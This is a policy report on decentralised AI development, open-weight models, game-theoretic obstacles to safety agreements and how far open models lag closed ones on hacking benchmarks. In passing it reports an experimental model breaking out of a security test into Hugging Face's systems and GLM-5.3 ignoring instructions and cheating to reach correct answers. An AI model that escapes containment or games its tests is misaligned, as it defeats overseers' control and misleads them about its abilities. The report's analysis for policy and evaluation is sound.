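# Decentralised AI development and global cooperation on AI safety

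## What is decentralised AI development, and what would cooperation on safety require?

In decentralised AI development, many independent actors build and adapt artificial intelligence, and no single body can control the process. The opposite is concentrated development, in which one project, or a small number of authorised ones, builds all of the most capable systems. Practice in late 2026 falls between the two. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, train the strongest models. Some of these companies publish their finished models for anyone to download, and a far larger number of firms, universities and hobbyists then modify and share them.

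Cooperation on AI safety here means governments agreeing on precautions against harms that cross borders. The usual worries are that AI will help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, or that a system will operate outside anyone's control. Agreement seems easiest when there are only a few well-known developers, and it gets harder as more people become able to build or alter a capable model.

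### How developers make a model

Today's leading models are neural networks, which process information through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it.

Pre-training comes first and needs the most compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in the run. The developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm corrects the weights when the network gets something wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model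 with broad knowledge, not specialised for any particular task.

The developer then fine-tunes the base model, which means training it further on narrower material or by rewarding good answers. At this stage developers also train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning takes a moderate amount of compute and a great deal of human labour, though machine-generated training data is reducing the labour needed.

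Deployment puts the model to use. The developer usually adds other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests, and then either runs the model for customers or shares the weights. A single answer costs very little compared with a training run, but the cost recurs with every use. It is higher for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

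Building a leading AI system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but adapting an existing one can cost far less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used the outputs of its R1 model to fine-tune another of its models, reportedly for about $10,000. This technique, called distillation, trains one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Some researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples. The $10,000 excludes pre-training, but once somebody else has published a pre-trained model, a newcomer has to pay only for the fine-tuning.

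### Closed models, open weights and "open source"

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers use the model through a service, so it can refuse some uses, watch for abuse and tighten its safeguards when a new danger appears. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and then remove its safeguards, as Hall pointed out in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (2026).

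Developer control can also hinder defenders. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models. According to Hall, safety restrictions kept these models from analysing some of the malicious code, and Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model instead.

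People often loosely call such models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, asks for more than weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the definition requires. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) likewise explains that "open source" in AI mainly means open weights. A public consortium in Switzerland went further, releasing the weights, data and training code together for a national model it trained on public supercomputers.

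The difference matters less for a safety rule than for science. Nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without its data and code, but the weights alone are enough to repurpose it. For this reason, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats access to the weights as the main concern for governance.

Someone who can download a model may still be unable to run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which are in effect its weights. The full file takes up about 5.6 terabytes, and even a compressed version needs about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer with a consumer graphics card can handle (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Other open-weight models are small enough to run on a phone or laptop, and those are the ones most people download.

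### Three ways development spreads

The most common kind of decentralisation begins when a developer publishes weights and other people modify them. Hugging Face now holds more than 3 million public models, and developers have built more than 170,000 of them on Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Professional developers adapt published models as well as amateurs. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* reported from an earlier Hugging Face survey that most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Some of these adaptations involved new training, and others only converted the model to suit particular chips. Publishing weights therefore opens AI development to companies, universities, individuals and states, since anyone,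 including an army or a ministry, can download the files.

Development is also decentralised when organisations in different countries train their own models. Training is expensive, so most of these organisations are companies, along with a few publicly funded projects like the Swiss one. Most significant models still come from two countries. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a count for 2025 of 59 significant models from the United States, 35 from China, and one each from France and the United Kingdom.

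A rarer possibility is a single training run that pools hardware belonging to many independent owners, usually over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reserves the term decentralised training for this case, and uses distributed training for a run that one developer spreads over several sites but still controls. The distinction matters because a government that wants to stop a distributed run can deal with one company. Decentralised training involves small firms and individuals who own suitable chips. By mid-2025 two start-ups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, had trained models of about 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, though nobody had yet managed a run without a coordinator.

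### Who builds the leading models, and whom a treaty binds

Three American companies make the best-known closed models at the frontier, meaning at or near the highest capability at a given time: Anthropic with Claude, OpenAI with GPT and Google with Gemini. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score among publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models, about three months behind the closed frontier. The leading American open-weight model, Ergo, which Amazon (2026) had released on 1 December, was about six months behind. Companies may hold stronger models that they have not released.

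Several other Chinese developers of open-weight models trail Moonshot, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu (which makes the GLM models) and Xiaomi. In the United States, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab also publish weights, as does Mistral in France.

A treaty directly binds the states that join it. It binds companies, universities and private individuals only through the law of a state with authority over them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon are subject to American law, and Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek to Chinese law, so an agreement between the two governments could cover the makers of nearly every leading model when they train it. Companies can also make their own promises, but those are not treaty obligations.

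The United States and China could not enforce an agreement against a programmer in a third country who downloads and fine-tunes Kimi unless that country also joined, passed a law and had some way to detect the fine-tuning. A pooled training run could have participants under dozens of legal systems, perhaps with none of them in charge.

### What an agreement needs

An effective agreement needs a shared rule, a way to identify everyone the rule covers, a way to check whether they comply (which arms-control specialists call verification), and a response when they do not. Governments could, for example, agree on a simple rule that requires developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it and to hold back any model that fails.

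Kimi K3.1 Pro is a convenient test case because it has been available both with and without published weights. Moonshot released it as a hosted service in late October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). For those twelve days it was in practice a closed model. Moonshot had also done a version of what the imagined rule would require. Its launch post described how the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, and then deliberately reduced that ability before publishing the weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called that section of the post unusual for a model launch.

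Writing the rule is manageable while the model is a hosted service. The parties have to agree on which abilities to test and what result counts as a failure, and "release" means the day the service opens. In mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for this even among original developers, so one company could publish a model that another would have judged too dangerous to release. Once people can download and modify a model, the parties must also decide which versions need testing. If every modified version needs a new test, the rule would apply to the makers of 170,000 Qwen derivatives, many of whom changed very little. If only the original needs one, the rule would not cover versions altered specifically to restore what the developer removed.

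It is easy to identify who the rule covers for the service, because Moonshot runs it and sells access under its own name, but much harder for the copies. It helps a little that downloads on Hugging Face are very concentrated. According to figures in 华尔街见闻, 1.5% of the model repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. A regulator could concentrate on those, although there are still some 44,000 of them out of nearly 3 million. A person who has retrained a model for a crime also has no reason to upload it anywhere.

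To check compliance with a closed model, inspectors can ask the company for access to the version that customers use and rerun the tests. They would have to do this repeatedly, since the company can replace the model at any time. Such inspection is not yet normal practice. Özcan and colleagues found no way for outsiders to confirm that developers carry out their own safety policies, and they cite Meta, which released its most advanced open-weight models of the time without publishing an assessment against its own framework. Downloaded copies are harder to check, because the tests were run on the file that Moonshot published, and fine-tuning turns it into a different file. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it, and standard evaluations often missed the change.

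Hosted models and models with published weights differ most in how a breach can be handled. If a hosted model turns out to be dangerous, the government can order the company to withdraw or repair it, and a change on the company's servers reaches every user. If the weights are published, the developer can delete the original page and issue a safer version, but existing copies keep working. Licence terms are a weak substitute. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. A government can still fine the original developer, which may make its next release more careful but doesn't affect the copies already downloaded. Hedlin wants more American open-weight models, but accepts that, for this reason, they will probably need a different kind of safety rule.

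Governments could also control some uses of a released model through data centres. Running a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro for many users requires specialised chips, usually in a data centre, and a government can order the data centre's owner to cut a customer off. Kryś and colleagues use this point to argue that releasing weights is not equivalent to giving everyone the capability. The argument is weakest for small models, which need no data centre, and it would fail for networks in which volunteers' machines train or run a model together with nobody in charge. Pooled training would also undermine the testing rule, because participants may already hold working copies of the model before anyone has decided to release it.

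## Why do agreements become harder as more actors can build powerful AI?

Having more actors creates several different problems. A state may doubt that others will keep an agreement, a laboratory may misjudge its own model, and a single user may want to do harm. Economists and philosophers developed most of the relevant theory before anyone could download a capable model, and some of it applies to decentralised AI better than the rest.

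### Best effort, total effort and the weakest link

Protection from AI catastrophe is what economists call a public good. Everyone benefits, including people who did nothing to provide it, and one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Governments pay for public goods at home through taxes, but no one can tax governments to pay for global ones. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, point out that a company or country that invests in safety bears the full cost but gets only part of the benefit, so it is tempted to leave safety work to others.

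How much the number of actors matters depends on how their efforts combine, which is how the economist Scott Barrett sorted global public goods in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Deflecting an asteroid takes one best effort, and a rich country would probably do it alone to save itself. Slowing climate change depends on total effort, since emissions from everywhere add up. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link, because an outbreak in any country could have spread to all the others again. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* notes that Somalia's government collapsed in 1991 and expresses doubt that the same campaign would succeed now.

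AI safety has elements of all three. Finding a reliable way to stop a model from helping with weapons is a best-effort problem, because one laboratory can solve it and publish the answer. Ordinary misuse such as fraud depends more on total effort, because it falls as more developers take care. A rule against releasing catastrophically dangerous models is a weakest-link problem. If one of 50 developers publishes the weights of a model that could design a pandemic virus, the other 49 achieve very little by holding theirs back.

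A release rule is harder to achieve than smallpox eradication was, for two reasons. First, it has to hold every year at every developer, whereas countries could stop vaccinating once smallpox was gone. Second, the weakest link in AI may be a company that profits from the release, while the weakest link against smallpox was a poor country that wanted the disease gone and needed help. A release rule is partly a case of "mutual restraint", or agreeing what states ought not to do, which Barrett's book covers in a separate chapter.

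Agreements are also harder to enforce when they have more parties. Barrett explains why using the example of pollution in the Great Lakes (in *Cross-Cutting Issues*, International Task Force on Global Public Goods, 2006). The United States and Canada can each threaten to stop cleaning up if the other stops. This threat is believable because cleaning up alone isn't worth the cost to either country. With many countries, it stops being believable, because those that abandoned a joint effort to punish one defector would mostly hurt themselves. When the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, the other members went ahead without it. Similarly, two AI powers could each threaten to drop a testing rule if the other did, but thirty countries would be unlikely to stop testing their own models because a thirty-first had published a dangerous one. A treaty can use other penalties,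 such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

One reply is that only a few countries matter. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, the United States and China together spend more on AI than the rest of the world. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that such states may form a "privileged group", with enough resources and enough at stake to provide a public good even if others don't contribute. This reply is strong for models that only the leaders can build, but weaker for anything they publish or that a follower can reproduce and publish a few months later.

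### The unilateralist's curse

Having more developers can lead to more mistakes, even if they all mean well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which each member can take some action that affects everyone, and does so if it looks beneficial on balance. Their estimates contain random errors. The most optimistic member's estimate determines whether the action is taken, even if the group's average estimate is good.

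One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and had not. Another is the hydrogen bomb. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was itself dangerous.

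If each of N actors independently has a probability p of making a given mistake, the probability that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has a 2% chance per year of releasing a model that does grave harm. With 5 developers, the chance of at least one such release in a year is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%. With 50 developers, it is about 64%, the same as for 5 developers over ten years. To bring the yearly risk with 50 developers back down to about 10%, each would have to cut its own risk from 2% to about 0.2%.

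These figures assume that developers make mistakes independently. In practice they read much of the same research and often run the same tests. If all 50 relied on one verdict, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a harmful release would be 2%, the same as for one developer. If they relied on five independent verdicts, the chance would be about 10%.

Shared judgement also has a drawback, because one mistake can affect every developer at once. Suppose that a flaw in a test everyone uses gives each developer a 20% chance of a harmful release one year in ten, and no risk in other years. Each developer's average risk is still 2% a year. With 50 developers, the chance of at least one harmful release in a given year is 10%, compared with 64% if their risks were independent, but a bad year would bring about ten of them. The expected number is one a year either way. Correlation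 therefore reduces the expected damage a great deal if the first harmful release does all the damage, but not if each release adds a similar amount.

Most released models do nothing terrible, and none of the roughly 3 million public models on Hugging Face has caused a global catastrophe. If each had carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing one, the probability of seeing no catastrophe so far would be only about 5%. N must therefore be the number of people who hold a model capable of great harm and could release it, which is much smaller than the number who publish models. The good record of weaker models is little help in predicting how fast N will grow.

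The curse also weakens when the danger is obvious. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, shows that the probability of a mistake approaches certainty as the number of actors grows, unless the action is so harmful that no one's error could make it look good. Well-meaning developers are most likely to make this mistake with a model whose harms only slightly outweigh its benefits.

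A developer who knows about the curse can allow for it by asking whether the model would still seem worth releasing if everyone else had decided against it. In one version of the mathematical model, where both the true values and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each of two actors should proceed only if it estimates the benefit to be above 0.54, and each of four only if it estimates the benefit to be above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* makes the related point that people often treat the curse as applying to any kind of agent, when it depends on how the agents reason. But to allow for the curse in this way, a developer usually needs some idea of how many others face the same choice, and no one knows that number once people have copied a model's weights.

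Groups can also agree to decide together. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines. National laws can bind everyone within a country to a collective decision, but Bostrom and colleagues warn that relying on them between countries recreates the curse, because the country most favourable to an action is the most likely to permit it. Conversely, if a treaty needs every signatory to ratify it, one overly pessimistic government can block it, and the chance of this also rises with the number of signatories.

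Acting alone has sometimes done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones, but they accept that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. Whether to release a particular open-weight model therefore depends on whether the release would do more good than harm, and the curse is a reason for developers to trust their own answer less.

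### Races between developers

Developers may also cut corners because they want to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

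Armstrong and colleagues then worked out the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en) for n teams, or zero if μ is at least en. The table gives results from their formulas for an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, 2 teams | Chance of disaster, 5 teams |
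|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in this model because each team has a smaller chance of winning. Cutting safety improves that chance, and the team faces the extra risk only if it wins. Knowing about rivals adds to the danger because a team that learns one is close behind has a reason to cut safety. Lower enmity makes the race much safer. With five uninformed teams, halving enmity to 0.5 reduces the risk from 60% to 20%.

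Extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in this situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

In the model, teams are better off not knowing what their rivals can do, which complicates arms control because checking compliance requires that knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. The model also assumes that no agreement exists, so it can't show whether openness is worth the risk once there is one. In any case, public leaderboards already reveal much of what rivals can do.

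In this model, the race ends when the first powerful AI appears, and only the winner's safety matters. It therefore describes a few companies at the frontier. A careless developer six months behind them has no effect in the model, but could still be the weakest link if it later publishes a dangerous AI model.

Rivals may also prefer restraint if they are confident that others will hold back too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) ranks the outcomes for a country that understands the dangers. From best to worst, they are nobody racing, racing alone, everyone racing, and holding back alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma, in which a country does best by holding back if it trusts its rival to do the same. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is the best outcome, so each side races whatever it expects the other to do.

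Researchers disagree about which game-theory model describes AI development. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) sets out conditions under which everyone accelerates even though all would be better off with restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a model in which the harms of winning can outweigh the benefits, so actors could support a moratorium out of self-interest. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. The disagreement is largely about whether leaders believe the winner could control what it had built. If they do, winning is worthwhile and the prisoner's dilemma fits.

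Even in a stag hunt, where each actor prefers to hold back if all the others do, cooperation gets harder as the number of actors grows. If a government is 95% sure that each rival will hold back, and the rivals' choices are independent, it can be only about 60% sure that all of ten rivals will, and about 8% sure that all of fifty will. Reliable inspection would help more than goodwill, since everyone may already want the agreement to work.

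### Destructive technology in many hands

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom considers people who want to cause harm. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, but the secret would have got out anyway, and some people would have destroyed cities for revenge, for money or to see what would happen.

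Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He argues that states currently can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and that no reliable mechanism makes countries cooperate when vital interests are at stake. He also argues that people's motives vary widely, and that a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

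The few people who would use a technology for mass killing matter more as access spreads. If one person in a million would do so, a hundred people with access would almost certainly include none of them, but ten million would include about ten. A more destructive technology can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to use. Bostrom compares a five-person team that needs a year to build one small nuclear bomb with a similar team that needs a year to make a pathogen able to kill billions. Most cities would probably survive in a world with teams of the first kind, but civilisation might not last more than a few years if the second kind existed.

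A downloadable model would create this sort of vulnerability if it gave ordinary small groups that second ability. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service, rather than letting anyone buy a machine. A closed AI model is a similar arrangement, and publishing the weights is more like selling the machine.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the world is moving in this direction. He had yet to see anyone show in data that guns, germs, computer hacking and other tools let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, though many people say they do. He also warns against designing policy around extreme and very unlikely cases, a warning that is especially important here because Bostrom's general solution would require worldwide surveillance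 in real time.

Wide access also helps defenders, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation, and many more people want to protect a network than to destroy civilisation. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability closes once protection becomes affordable. How quickly this happens depends on the threat. A company can release a software patch within a day, though customers still have to install it. Developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best. There is therefore more reason to worry about biological weapons than about most cyberattacks.

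### Why nuclear material is a poor guide

In spring 2023, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international body for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon backed the idea, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The comparison is appealing because limits on nuclear weapons have worked fairly well. Bostrom wrote in 2019 that nine states had nuclear weapons and that no private group was believed ever to have had one.

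But that job was easier because an atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are difficult and expensive to produce. Anyone who learned how a bomb worked still had to obtain one of these materials, which spread much more slowly than the knowledge. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States, and Bostrom writes that without its spies it would have needed only another year or two.

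A trained model has no such ingredient. Even the full Kimi K3.1 Pro file fits on one large hard drive, and copying it leaves the original intact. Inspectors can detect a plutonium theft by weighing what remains, but they can't detect copied weights this way because nothing is missing. A government that promises to delete a model also can't prove that it kept no copy, whereas it could hand over plutonium. *The Tragedy of Productivity* adds that developers can modify the weights and may be able to train models in secret.

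Specialised chips, which are physical and hard to make, are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium. Inspectors could in principle count chips and watch the large sites where developers train new models. That would give them some control over who builds the next frontier model, but much less over people who already have a copy of the latest one.

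## How soon do leading capabilities reach models that anyone can download?

An agreement among the leading companies protects the public only until someone else publishes a model of similar ability. Most tests in 2026 put that delay at four to eight months.

Testers usually measure this lag by giving the same tasks to an open-weight model and several older closed ones. They find the closed model with the most similar score and count the months between the two release dates. If the lag is four months, a model that anyone can download in June is roughly as capable as one a company first offered in February. The comparison leaves out models that companies have not released, so the lag behind the best model in existence is probably longer.

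### A British test of hacking ability

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published one of the most detailed comparisons, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The comparison covers two Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek V4-Pro, from April 2026, and GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June under its international name, Z.ai.

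One part of the study used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. UK AISI graded 18 of them as suitable for a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years' experience and 8 for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes.) At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

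The other part used simulated networks. In the main one, "The Last Ones", a model has to break into a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then got stuck. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been one of the best hacking models even when it was new.

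UK AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading models in hacking. Its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but UK AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so real costs may differ. At these prices, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts partly make up for a weaker model, but they don't help with a step that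 the model never manages.

UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few networks. When a model gets stuck, the testers also can't tell whether it lacks a hacking skill or the ability to keep a long job going. The networks had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-protected company would be harder to attack. But UK AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to maximise their performance. The study tested only hacking, so its figures can't be applied to biology or other fields.

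In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. The July study compared open-weight models with closed models from before those jumps, so it could not show how long open-weight models would take to match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it between those dates. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the cyberattack test "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts,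 while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven.

The difference was larger on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Models try to turn each flaw into a working attack and score points for each stage they complete. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, Kimi K3 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. The American models reached the most serious stage, running any code on the target, in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, and K3 never did. The testers had switched off the American models' public filters to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from them than these scores suggest. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

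Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August, and by September the model had narrowed this gap considerably. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could in April. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of GLM-5.3. In *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, Abdullahi (2026) describes GLM-5.3 as close to Mythos Preview rather than equal to it.

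Other testers also found GLM-5.3 to be a strong model. Japan's AI Safety Institute measured its ability to write attack code at more than twice that of its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) calls this the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. One success may take many attempts, so the result doesn't show how reliably the model can complete these attacks. In separate tests, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 ignored instructions and sometimes cheated to get the right answer (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). A score that counts only correct answers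 can therefore exaggerate a model's skill.

Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser. Because the software was real, the result is harder to dismiss as a quirk of scoring. The model was given security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It reverse-engineered the fixes and built working exploits for six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The result weakens the argument that defenders can rely on quick patches, since attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw.

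### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of the lag depend heavily on the tests used. DeepSeek's own results put DeepSeek V4-Pro about two months behind the best American models, but CAISI (2026) tested it on nine benchmarks in cyber security, software engineering, natural science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and found it eight months behind, level with GPT-5.

CAISI combined the benchmarks using a method that psychologists developed for school exams. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

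σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, weighting the five fields equally. Its figure deserves more trust than DeepSeek's because CAISI chose the benchmarks before seeing any scores, and some of them were private. A developer can choose which results to publish, and answers to public tests can end up in its model's training data.

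The same problem appears with GLM-5.2. Zhipu placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in a different programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 91% to GPT-5.5's 96% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, but 42% to 78% on PortBench. Many models now do so well on the older public tests that their scores barely differ.

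Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, slightly more than the three months it had found in October 2025 (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). The general gap therefore grew a little on Epoch's index while UK AISI saw the gap in hacking shrink. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a separate Epoch index for hacking to assess GLM-5.3.

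| Model | Who measured it | What they measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | General ability | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI | General ability | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI | Simulated network attack | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General ability | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
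| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Best open-weight models, early 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they use different tasks. Open-weight models do better on short tasks than on long ones, which matters because a serious attack is a long task. But even the results for long tasks show a lag of months rather than years. Raschka's estimate for December, about three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, is at the low end.

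A lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as DeepSeek V4-Pro and scored 1,260 on CAISI's scale to DeepSeek's 800, which gives it roughly 13 times the odds of solving a given task. The lag is especially misleading just after the leaders make a jump. If an open-weight model equals the best closed model of four months ago and a much better closed model then appears, the lag is still four months that day, even though the difference in ability has grown. The lag then grows by a month for each month that no open-weight model matches the new one.

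That may explain why the accounts of GLM-5.3 differ. Mythos Preview did not yet exist six or seven months before GLM-5.3's release, so Barry's index ranks GLM-5.3 below it. Anthropic's tests focused on building exploits, which seems to be one of GLM-5.3's particular strengths.

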